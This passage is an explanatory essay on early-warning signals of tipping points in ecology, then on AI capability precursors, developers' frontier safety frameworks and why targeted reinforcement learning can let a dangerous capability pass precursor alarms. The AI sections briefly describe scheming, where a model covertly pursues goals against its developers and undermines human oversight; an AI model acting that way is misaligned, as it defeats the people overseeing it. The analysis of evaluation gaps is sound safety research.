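Malpas found that about 85% of species gave their strongest signal when they were the one under stress, whereas the predator in the model by Boerlijst and colleagues gave no warning signal. Malpas applied random variation to every consumer's metabolism, which may explain the difference by making it more likely that some of the variation would push the food web along its critical direction.

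How a species responded to stress elsewhere depended on its relationship to the stressed one. When the signal was strong, three patterns were common:

| Relationship to the stressed species | Autocorrelation | Biomass | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its predator | Rises | Falls | Loses its food |
| Its prey | Rises | Grows | Loses a predator |
| Its competitor | Falls | Grows | Gains food |

The best predictor of a species' signal was the change in how much of its biomass was passing to predators, relative to its size. Malpas attributes this to the speed of regulation. Heavy predation removes surplus biomass quickly, so fluctuations are short. When predation eases, regulation depends more on slower metabolic losses, so fluctuations last longer even if the species is thriving.

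Close dependence on the stressed species also strengthened the signal. Predators that ate nothing else had an average τ of 0.6, compared with 0.12 for those with two kinds of prey. However, only 2% of the predators were such specialists, so a monitoring programme would be unlikely to have chosen one.

Prey produced most of the strong false alarms, which Malpas defines as rising autocorrelation in a species whose biomass is growing. That definition suits someone trying to protect the prey. But the food web was approaching a tipping point in every scenario, so for someone concerned with the whole ecosystem, the same signal would be a correct warning from an unexpected species. Looking at biomass and autocorrelation together can help tell the two situations apart, and might indicate which neighbouring species is at risk.

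These patterns come from ample simulated data, with 8,000 time steps at each of 101 stress levels. The simulations also stressed only one species at a time, whereas pollution or warming would affect many at once. A species might then be the prey of one stressed species and the competitor of another.

### Monitoring several quantities

One remedy is to measure several variables and search for the combination that recovers most slowly, instead of guessing it in advance. Weinans and colleagues do this by rescaling the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, then finding the direction in which successive observations differ least. In a model of three connected populations, the method found the direction with the highest autocorrelation, and a disturbance along it took longer to fade than one along the direction of fastest recovery. The method works better than a search for the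 highest variance when noise levels differ between variables, but worse when records are short or infrequently sampled.

A search of this kind can find a quantity aligned with the critical direction, but it doesn't help when environmental variation barely pushes the system along that direction. When only adult deaths vary in the predator model, the system hardly moves that way, so even complete records of juveniles, adults and predators would show little sign of the slowing. To detect it, an observer would have to disturb the juveniles deliberately and time their recovery.

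Another approach is to add other measurements, such as behaviour and body size. Cerini and colleagues tested this in their copper experiment on *Paramecium*. They dated each change by when the polluted populations diverged from unpolluted ones. They defined collapse as a fall below 10% of earlier abundance, which happened about 121 hours after copper was first added.

| Measurement | Time before collapse at which it diverged |
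|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 48 hours |
| Body length | 30 hours |
| CV of abundance | 26 hours |
| Abundance | 10 hours |

Measuring speed gave almost twice as much notice as the CV, a gain of about one *Paramecium* generation. The order of the middle two is less certain because the date for body length is uncertain by more than the gap between them. A second statistical method, which did not rely on the unpolluted populations, gave the same order for speed, body length and abundance. Of three early-warning statistics, Cerini and colleagues single out only the CV as a possible signal, and they caution that such statistics are prone to false alarms.

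Combining the measurements also made each one easier to interpret. Swimming speed dropped and then levelled off before cell numbers fell, so someone watching speed alone might have concluded the cells had adapted to the copper. The later decline in body length pointed to continuing harm.

However, the early change in speed is probably not a sign of critical slowing down. Copper interferes with feeding in these cells, and Cerini and colleagues attribute the slower swimming to a shortage of energy. Speed gave an early warning because copper harmed the populations through a process that also slowed swimming. An alarm based on swimming speed and calibrated with copper would have missed the collapse of the populations exposed to flatworms, in which neither speed nor body length changed clearly.

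## The speed and noise that come with a driver

In the *Paramecium* experiment, copper built up over ten days, whereas the flatworms arrived all at once. Drivers often differ in speed and in how much random variation they add to a system. Either difference can change a warning signal, even if two drivers take the system along the same stability–resilience path.

### When a driver outruns recovery

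The effect of a driver's speed depends on how long the driver takes to reach the fold compared with how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. In the fold equation, with the curvature a set to 1, recovery takes about 1/(2√μ) units of time. If the driver reduces μ at a steady rate v, the time left before the fold is μ/v. The two times are equal when

μ = (v/2)^(2/3)

Beyond that point, the equilibrium moves faster than the system can follow, so the fluctuations have no time to reflect any further slowing.

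Suppose μ starts at 0.5, where λ is 1.41. A driver with v = 0.001 takes 500 time units to reach the fold, and the system keeps up until λ falls to about 0.16. A driver eight times as fast takes 62.5 time units, and the system keeps up only until λ falls to about 0.32. The variance can therefore rise roughly ninefold under the slow driver before the system falls behind, but only about 4.5-fold under the fast one.

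The fast driver also leaves less data. The system has time for about 470 successive recoveries on the slow approach and about 59 on the fast one. Observations within the same recovery largely repeat one another, so the number of recoveries limits how well anyone can estimate variance or autocorrelation.

Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, measured this loss in simulations of a harvested population. They raised the harvest rate from 1.6 to 2.8 at four speeds, with 100 runs at each speed and a fixed interval between observations. In each run they removed the slow trend, then calculated standard deviation and autocorrelation over a moving window half the length of the record. They counted a rise as significant if its Kendall's τ exceeded 97.5% of the values from randomised records with the same variance and overall autocorrelation.

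| Rise in harvest rate per time step | Steps from 1.6 to 2.8 | Runs with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 500 | 60–68% |
| 0.0012 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 0.0006 | 2,000 | 94–98% |
| 0.0003 | 4,000 | 100% |

The ranges cover both statistics, which did about equally well. Faster ramps produced shorter records, but even when van der Bolt and colleagues gave every ramp the same number of observations, the rise was harder to detect under a fast driver.

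They then kept the driver unchanged and slowed the system, multiplying both its internal dynamics and its random disturbances by a factor ε. Every record contained the last 2,500 observations before the collapse. At full speed (ε = 1), 94–96% of runs showed a significant rise, compared with only 39–42% at ε = 0.2. Models of a lake, tropical tree cover and a population with an Allee effect showed the same pattern.

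A driver is therefore fast or slow only in relation to the system it acts on. Thirty seconds of data can be enough to study a person's balance, which the body corrects about three times a second, but several decades may be too short for an ice sheet. However, slow systems may take so long to collapse after passing the fold that people still have time to reverse the driver.

The yeast ramps were fast by this standard. They took less than two weeks to reach the tipping point from their shared starting condition, while fluctuations near the dilution fold lasted more than a week.

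### Experiments that changed only the speed

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of speed by applying the same driver at different rates. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, did this with a one-metre air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. They raised the voltage at a constant rate in each run and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. When the heating power reached about 600 watts, the duct, until then quiet, began to produce loud, regular pressure waves of the kind that can damage rocket engines.

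Faster heating delayed the transition but shortened the warning. At 120 millivolts a second, the waves started at a power about 470 watts higher than under very slow heating. In the fastest runs, the power reached its permitted maximum of 1,152 watts before the waves began. The time between the first warning and the onset fell as an inverse power of the heating rate, so each doubling of the rate cut the warning time by the same proportion. Pavithran and Sujith conclude that a very fast driver may leave too little time to act, even if the signal appears.

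The duct approaches a Hopf bifurcation, where oscillations replace a steady state, so these numbers do not apply to a fold. The delay is also a poor safety margin, because the system had already lost its stability and a large enough disturbance could have set off the waves at any moment.

Experiments on living populations are rarer. Clements, Baruah and Ozgul, in *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation* (2021), tested *Askenasia volvox*, a single-celled aquatic predator, under no warming, slow warming and fast warming. They kept three populations with different physical traits in habitats of two qualities and recorded population density and body size.

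Warming treatment and habitat quality affected the performance of abundance-based signals more than differences between the populations did. But one of the three warming treatments was no warming, so this result combines the effect of warming with the effect of its speed and is weaker evidence about speed than the heated duct provides. Signals that included body size were more reliable than those based on abundance alone, whatever the treatment.

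### The interval between observations

Two drivers of equal speed can still appear to give different warnings if observers sample them at different intervals. When λ falls from 1.2 to 0.4 per day, the correlation between successive daily counts more than doubles, to 0.67. The correlation between successive weekly counts rises only from almost zero to 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a record of ordinary length. The variance rises equally in both cases because it depends on how far the population strays, regardless of how often it is counted.

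*Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss* (2021) reports the same contrast in simulations, where coarse sampling weakened indicators based on autocorrelation while those based on variance stayed strong. Sampling more often helps only up to a point. Van der Bolt and colleagues observe that measuring the ocean's temperature every millisecond would add no information, because the ocean does not change that quickly.

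### Noise that changes with the driver

Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, write the formula for variance as

variance = h²/2k

where h is the noise strength and k is the recovery rate, the same quantity as λ. The correlation between successive days, e^(−k), does not contain h, so a driver that alters h can change the variance without changing the autocorrelation:

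| | Start | Recovery slows | Recovery slows and noise weakens | Noise grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, k, per day | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Noise, h² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation between successive days | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

In the third case, the driver has halved both k and h². The variance stays the same, but the autocorrelation rises as much as it would with constant noise. A dam might do this to a river's fish by degrading their habitat while evening out the floods that used to disturb them. If h² fell by more than half, the variance would fall as the population approached collapse.

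The last case is a false alarm. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that growing noise alone can push Kendall's τ for the variance close to 1 with no bifurcation nearby. Near a fold, the variance should grow as one over the square root of the remaining distance to it, so Masuda's method raises an alarm only when an accelerating curve of this general type fits the data much better than a straight line. The method detected the approaching fold in all 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, although its estimates of the fold's position varied considerably. It would not help where weakening noise keeps the variance flat, because there would be no accelerating rise to detect.

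A driver can also weaken the noise by lowering population density, if random losses are proportional to density. In the harvesting model, raising the harvest rate from 2 to 2.6 lowers density from 7.32 to 5. The variance then grows about 12-fold if the noise is constant, but less than 6-fold if the noise is proportional to density.

Proverbio and colleagues compared constant noise with several kinds of noise that depend on the system's state, including noise proportional to the state and noise tied to its rate of change. State-dependent noise could weaken or even reverse the usual rise in variance, but it did not affect autocorrelation. When the driver changed about as quickly as the system recovered, autocorrelation became less reliable, while variance still rose as expected.

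This might suggest using autocorrelation for drivers that alter the noise. It might also suggest using variance for fast drivers, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the heated duct, autocorrelation gave an early warning at all three speeds plotted, whereas variance rose only at about the time the waves began. In van der Bolt and colleagues' simulations, faster drivers worsened the performance of both statistics to a similar degree.

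### Noise in the yeast data

Proverbio and colleagues also looked for a combination of statistics that would give the earliest warning under different kinds of noise. They simulated a gene that activates itself and can settle at a low or a high level of activity. Along with variance and autocorrelation, they used Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a quantity's values are spread over their possible range:

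entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each value. With constant noise, the best combination gave variance a weight of 0.9, autocorrelation 0.1 and entropy zero. Entropy added nothing because, for a bell-shaped distribution, it depends only on the variance. With purely state-dependent noise, which can distort that shape, the best choice was entropy alone.

They tested these ideas on the 2012 yeast data, which covered dilution factors from 250 to 1,600. For each statistic, they looked for the first dilution factor at which it was significantly higher than at 250, with a threshold of P < 0.01:

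| Statistic | First significant rise |
|---|---|
| Variance | 1,133 |
| Entropy | 1,000 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) combined with entropy | 750 |

Because entropy gave an earlier warning than variance, Proverbio and colleagues infer that the noise in the yeast was at least partly state-dependent. This is plausible given how much the populations' density fell, but it is not a measurement of the noise.

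The early alarm at 750 also calls for some caution. Their optimisation had left out the CV, and they added it after seeing it perform well on the same yeast data. They did not test the combination on the sugar series, so its advantage might not hold under a different driver. A significant rise also shows only that the population fluctuates more than it did at 250, not that collapse is near.

Entropy also would not solve the problem of a driver that halves both k and h². If the fluctuations keep their bell shape, both the variance and the entropy stay the same.

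Dilution may change the noise because each transfer carries over a random sample of cells. A 0.2-millilitre culture with 139,000 cells per microlitre, diluted 600-fold, passes on about 46,000 cells, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 0.5%. A culture of the same volume with 57,500 cells per microlitre, diluted 1,400-fold, passes on about 8,200 cells, which vary by about 1.1%. Pipetting errors add to this variation. The relative random error in the sample can therefore grow as dilution rises, even without any change in recovery.

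The 2012 yeast team argued that changing dilution noise did not create their early-warning signal. The long autocorrelation times near the fold support this argument, because stronger noise does not lengthen recovery.

Stronger noise can raise the measured autocorrelation by reducing the effect of errors in reading the density. Random reading errors lower the measured correlation, but they lower it less when the real fluctuations are larger. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reading errors have the same variance as the real fluctuations, the measured correlation is 0.25. If stronger noise quadruples the real variance, the measured correlation rises to 0.4. It cannot rise above the true value this way, so random reading errors cannot make a quick recovery appear to have an autocorrelation time of a week. Lasting differences between wells could, which is one reason the researchers excluded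 populations that seemed to have received different treatment.

Changing noise could still have contributed to the rise in the CV. The autocorrelation shows that recovery slowed, but not how much of that rise came from the slowing.

### Separating path, speed and noise

Dai and colleagues tested dilution, sugar and salt in fixed environments, so their comparison excludes the speed of change. They did not ramp the same driver at several speeds, which would have shown how much warning a population loses when that driver changes faster.

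To separate the path from the noise, an experimenter needs a measure of recovery that does not depend on the size of natural fluctuations. The most direct method is to disturb a settled population slightly and time its return. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* describes this as a way to judge how close an ecosystem is to a shift. Dai and colleagues used a close equivalent when they calculated λ from a day's growth. Random noise scatters the points around the growth curve but, unlike slower recovery, does not systematically make the curve steeper.

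Matching the noise is harder. One option is to remove a random fraction of each population every day, using the same sequence of fractions under both drivers and making the removals large enough to outweigh other disturbances. Another is to leave the noise alone and calculate it by rearranging the daily model's formula for variance:

σ² = V(1 − ρ²)

so anyone who has measured both the variance V and the recovery rate can work out how strong the shocks were.

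The yeast model shows how a difference in variance between drivers could be split into the effects of recovery speed and noise. At a resilience of about 80,000 cells per microlitre, the recovery rate λ is 0.45 under higher dilution and 1.09 under lower carrying capacity. With equal noise, the slower recovery would make the variance about 50% higher under dilution. If an experiment found it three times as high, the variance of the shocks would have to be twice as high under dilution.

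Dai and colleagues did not match the noise between drivers or report this calculation. There is some reason to expect the noise to differ, because the fraction of the culture carried over at each transfer changed in the dilution series but was always one part in 500 in the sugar series. Their growth measurements show that stability fell faster under dilution, regardless of the noise. It is uncertain how much of the gap in the CV came from this faster decline.

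## AI capability precursors and the training route used to validate them

Companies that build advanced AI models also rely on early indicators that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Testing for the full capability can be slow, expensive or hazardous, so developers often look for a precursor, a measurable ability or score that gives advance notice of the more dangerous one. A precursor that worked while models improved in one way may mislead once they improve in another. This is partly analogous to how a warning calibrated on diluted yeast comes late in yeast that are losing sugar.

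### What a precursor measures

Some precursors are components of the dangerous capability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) uses "precursor" only for abilities that a more advanced ability requires. Its main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. To work out that it needs to undermine human oversight, a system must first be able to work out that people can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls such abilities "but for" skills and proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list.

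Other precursors are easier tasks that models usually master sooner. For example, a model might be able to break into a poorly defended practice network before it can break into a bank, even though the first ability is not strictly necessary for the second.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the usual reasoning is that it is safe to continue scaling if tests find no precursor. This reasoning can fail if the dangerous capability follows the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or if it appears without the expected precursor.

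*Declare and Justify* (2024) says that a developer who relies on a precursor test must assume that the test measures the precursor properly, that the dangerous capability requires the precursor, and that the testers draw out the model's full ability. The developer must also assume a large enough "compute gap", meaning that a model needs considerably more training computation to reach the dangerous capability than to reach the precursor. The warning distance is therefore measured along a single driver, training computation.

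### How three developers use early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually involves tighter security and limits on use. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold instead.

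The same framework has a lower tier that is partly a precursor. It covers a model's ability to discover and use details of its own situation and to get around basic oversight. Google expects the risk of a model undermining human control to begin around this level, and starts periodic risk assessments once a model reaches it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety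 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed scores. In 2024 the company stopped using tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. One of its current thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress, plausibly caused by automation, that is twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. The threshold gives early warning of other dangers, since faster AI research could quickly lead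 to all of them.

Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes a lot of judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. Such a forecast does not depend on one test score, but it assumes that past progress is a guide to future models.

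### What prompts another test

Early frameworks tied retesting largely to compute, the computation used in training. OpenAI's first version called for tests at least every time "effective" compute doubled, according to a summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute also includes improvements in algorithms, so using three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. In 2024 Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training.

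Anthropic's policy no longer contains either trigger. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Google checks for changes in capability after post-training runs, and repeats the full assessment if a new version has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in principle, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

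Each kind of trigger could miss a dangerous capability that came from training on a narrow set of tasks:

| What prompts retesting | Example | How a narrow gain could escape |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Anthropic, 2024: fourfold increase in effective compute | The training uses too little compute to count |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic, 2026: report every three to six months | The capability arrives between reports |
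| Measured capability | Anthropic, 2026: release of a significantly more capable model | Overall ability hardly changes |
| A stage of training | Google, 2026: check after a post-training run | The check looks at the wrong abilities |

The last row depends on what Google checks. Its check uses a model's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A model that had improved at one dangerous task and little else might look unchanged on all of these. Google may also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations at this stage, which would be more likely to catch the change if they tested that task.

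### Two routes to the same capability

Compute scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation, which raises their general ability. The data cover a vast range of subjects, so many skills tend to improve together. Targeted reinforcement learning trains an existing model on a chosen kind of task, such as fixing faulty programs. The model makes many attempts, and rewarding the successful ones makes similar behaviour more likely. This improves the rewarded skills most directly, and the effect on other skills has to be measured.

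General training and reinforcement learning are two drivers, in the sense used for yeast. Either could give a model the same dangerous capability, but with a different mix of other skills. They overlap in practice, because developers commonly use both on the same model and can spread reinforcement learning over so many kinds of task that its effects come to resemble those of general training.

To calibrate a precursor under scaling, a developer could follow these steps:

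1. Train a series of models, each with more compute than the last.
2. Test every model on the precursor task and on the dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it.
3. Plot success on the dangerous task against the precursor score.
4. Find the precursor score at which the danger would become unacceptable, and set the alarm lower to allow time for safeguards.

The later part of this curve is often a guess, because no existing model has the dangerous capability yet. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That was reasonable for models improved by scaling, but it offers little reassurance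 about a model just trained intensively on one skill.

Even a perfectly measured curve covers only the combinations of skills that scaling produces. Larger models may do well on both the precursor and the dangerous task because general training has improved the skills each one requires. The precursor score can then predict skills it does not measure. If a developer trains one of those skills directly, the score may stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous.

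### An invented example with two skills

Suppose that a dangerous task has two steps, finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. A model completes the first step with probability *a*. Once it has found a flaw, it completes the second with probability *b*. Its overall chance of success is therefore

success = *a* × *b*

The precursor test measures only *a*. Under compute scaling the two skills improve in step, so *a* = *b* and success equals *a*². The developer sets the alarm at *a* = 0.5, which marks a success rate of 25%. All these numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the training route changes:

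| Training route | *a* | *b* | Success predicted from *a* | Actual success | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, earlier model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16% | 16% | No |
| Scaling, later model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Targeted at exploiting flaws | 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 36% | No |
| Targeted at finding flaws | 0.9 | 0.2 | 81% | 18% | Yes |

The model trained to exploit flaws succeeds more than twice as often as its precursor score predicts, but it does not trigger the alarm. The model trained to find flaws does trigger the alarm, even though it is less dangerous than the scaled model the alarm was designed to catch. The test measured *a* correctly in both cases, and the error came from assuming that *b* equalled *a*.

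Changing the training route can also shorten a warning without removing it. If the developer considers a 50% success rate unacceptable, a scaled model reaches this danger point when *a* is 0.71, after the alarm at 0.5. If targeted training has already raised *b* to 0.9, the model reaches the danger point when *a* is only 0.56, so the gap between the alarm and the danger point shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. If testing is infrequent, the model could easily pass both points between tests. If *b* is 1, the alarm and the danger point coincide.

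The developer could make the alarm safe for any value of *b* by setting it at *a* = 0.25. Because *b* cannot exceed 1, the success rate can never be higher than *a*, so the alarm would always sound by the time success reached 25%. But under scaling it would sound when success was only 6%, and the developer would have to run full tests on many models that were still far from dangerous.

"But for" skills are attractive mainly because a very low score on a skill the task requires rules out the danger, whatever the training route. The guarantee fails if a model can get around the requirement, for instance by exploiting flaws that others have published, or if poor testing makes *a* look lower than it is.

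Measuring *b* as well would solve the problem in this example, but real tasks may depend on many skills, some of which nobody has thought to measure. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* aims to identify every possible precursor for a given danger, which would help but would be difficult. Another option is to train a copy of the model on the dangerous task before testing it. The test then shows directly what targeted training can add, at least for the method and amount of training the testers try. OpenAI's first framework similarly called for fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities before evaluating them.

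### How far the yeast comparison goes

In this example, as in the yeast experiments, a relation learned along one path can fail on another. On a graph of *a* against *b*, scaling moves models along the diagonal, while targeted training moves them off it. Studying only models on the diagonal provides no evidence about the rest of the graph, just as experiments that only dilute yeast don't show how much warning to expect when sugar runs short.

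The precursor score can fall as the danger grows. If *a* drops from 0.5 to 0.4 while *b* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, success increases from 25% to 36%. Similarly, when dilution and carrying capacity both fell, the simulated yeast population recovered faster from small disturbances while losing resilience.

The mathematics of early-warning signals does not carry over to AI capability precursors. Variance and autocorrelation describe fluctuations around an equilibrium, whereas a precursor is a score on a test. Researchers have not shown that dangerous capabilities appear at a fold bifurcation, or that a model's level of capability has a basin of attraction that shrinks beforehand. A precursor therefore has no counterpart to the recovery rate λ, and looking for critical slowing down in a series of benchmark scores would be a mistake.

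Near a smooth fold, recovery eventually slows even under a driver that gives little warning. No comparable rule forces a precursor score to rise before a dangerous AI capability appears, which makes such capabilities harder to anticipate in this respect.

Developers also choose the threshold for a dangerous capability and sometimes change it, whereas a yeast population collapses at its fold whether or not anyone has defined one. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, noting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

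A developer usually knows which driver is at work, while a fishery manager may not. *Declare and Justify* suggests that evaluators could track what goes into a model's capabilities if developers report it honestly. A developer can also test a model directly on some dangerous tasks in a controlled setting, then return to an earlier saved version. A fishery manager can't push a fish stock past its tipping point to locate it and then restore the stock to its earlier state.

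Replicates are much scarcer for large AI models than for yeast. A company trains only a few of its largest models in each generation and often changes several parts of the training at once. *Declare and Justify* points out that there may be few generations left before models become dangerous, which makes it hard to establish a track record for any precursor.

Small models take little enough compute to train repeatedly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) calibrates a warning on many training runs with different random starting points. The warning combines a behaviour score with a sign that the model has formed a particular internal circuit, because either alone gives false alarms under some conditions. In these experiments, the capability appeared after 1.11 to 1.36 times as many training steps as the warning. For a warning at step 10,000, the capability would be due between steps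 11,100 and 13,600.

The calibration also needs runs in which the capability never appears, because otherwise a warning that always sounds would seem perfect. The paper does not show that the method works for the most advanced models. It advises developers to measure their own interval and to recertify the warning after any training change that could alter when the capability emerges.

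## Evidence on precursors under targeted reinforcement learning

If all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, a precursor would work however the model was trained, because one score would indicate all the others. Scores on standard tests are in fact surprisingly correlated.

### A few abilities behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Base models have had general training on text but no post-training. The 77 models came from 21 families, each a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size.

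The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that best capture the differences between models. One average, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second, weighted towards mathematics and coding, and a third, mostly programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each model family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

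Ruan and colleagues also used these averages as precursors, to predict how well models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They fitted the relation on models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such predictions are more accurate than those based on compute or model size. This is a reason to retest models when their scores rise rather than when their compute does.

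The 97% doesn't rule out an exceptional model of the kind an alarm should catch, because the sampled models differ widely in general ability. Suppose general ability spreads scores on some test by a standard deviation of 20 points, and everything else spreads them by 5. General ability then explains 94% of the variance. If targeted training raised one of the 77 models by 30 points on that test alone, the figure would drop only to about 92%.

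The sample also predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. Ruan and colleagues found similar results for models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but instruction training differs from intensive training on one kind of task.

### When abilities rise in different proportions

The equations that Ruan and colleagues use show what a precursor needs in order to survive a change of training route. Let S be the list of a model's underlying abilities. Applied to a precursor and a dangerous task, the equations are

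precursor score = γ · S

log-odds of success = β · S + α

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. γ and β are lists of weights for how much each ability contributes to the precursor and to the dangerous task, respectively, and α is a constant. If the two lists are proportional, a given precursor score always indicates the same danger. Otherwise, the danger at a given score depends on the model's mix of abilities, which depends on how the developer trained it.

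For an invented example, suppose the dangerous task depends equally on general ability and programming, while the precursor gives programming only a fifth of the weight of general ability. The model starts with a 10% chance of success:

| Training route | Gain in general ability | Gain in programming | Rise in precursor score | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 45% |
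| Targeted at programming | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Targeted training makes the model as dangerous as the other route does, but raises the precursor score by only a third as much. The geometry is the same as on the map of two environmental drivers for yeast, where the contours cross.

A second precursor that gave more weight to programming would solve the problem here. With as many sufficiently different precursors as there are abilities, a developer could work out S and predict the danger under any route. Since three averages capture most of the variation among base models, a small set of tests might reveal much of S. But principal component analysis can only find abilities in which the sampled models differ, so no analysis of base models would find an ability that they all lacked until reinforcement learning created it.

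### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning creates abilities and how often it makes existing ones more reliable. One way to tell is to give a model many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The two models look very different when each gets a single attempt. Given 200 attempts, however, the base model has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once, so it could already find the solution before reinforcement learning.

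Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had a few attempts, but the base models did better when both had many. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that models trained for longer on more varied tasks could solve some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

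Whether targeted reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability or creates new abilities affects which precursors would carry over. If it mainly improves reliability, a developer can estimate what it might bring out by giving the model hundreds of attempts at the dangerous task before this training. That estimate will be too low if the training creates new abilities.

Better reliability can itself be dangerous, because a single mistake can make a long task fail. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack 70% of the time succeeds at the whole attack 3% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 60% of the time. A precursor that tested single steps would rise by about a third, while the success rate for the whole attack would rise about twentyfold.

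Another uncertainty is how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, since a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

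One would expect this pattern if skills learned from checkable tasks carried over only partly to work that requires judgement. But METR tested finished models, which had been through both general training and reinforcement learning, and either kind of training might leave models weaker at judgement than at checkable tasks. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it.

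Heavy reinforcement learning has not always produced sudden jumps. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress on programming that year. By August, Greenblatt estimated that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress was noticeably faster, but there was no very large jump. Such a jump would be the worst case for a developer who tests only every few months. However, this evidence concerns a general trend on software tasks, and a narrow dangerous skill could still have changed differently.

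### Pretraining loss as a precursor

The broadest available precursor is how well a base model predicts text, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers already track.

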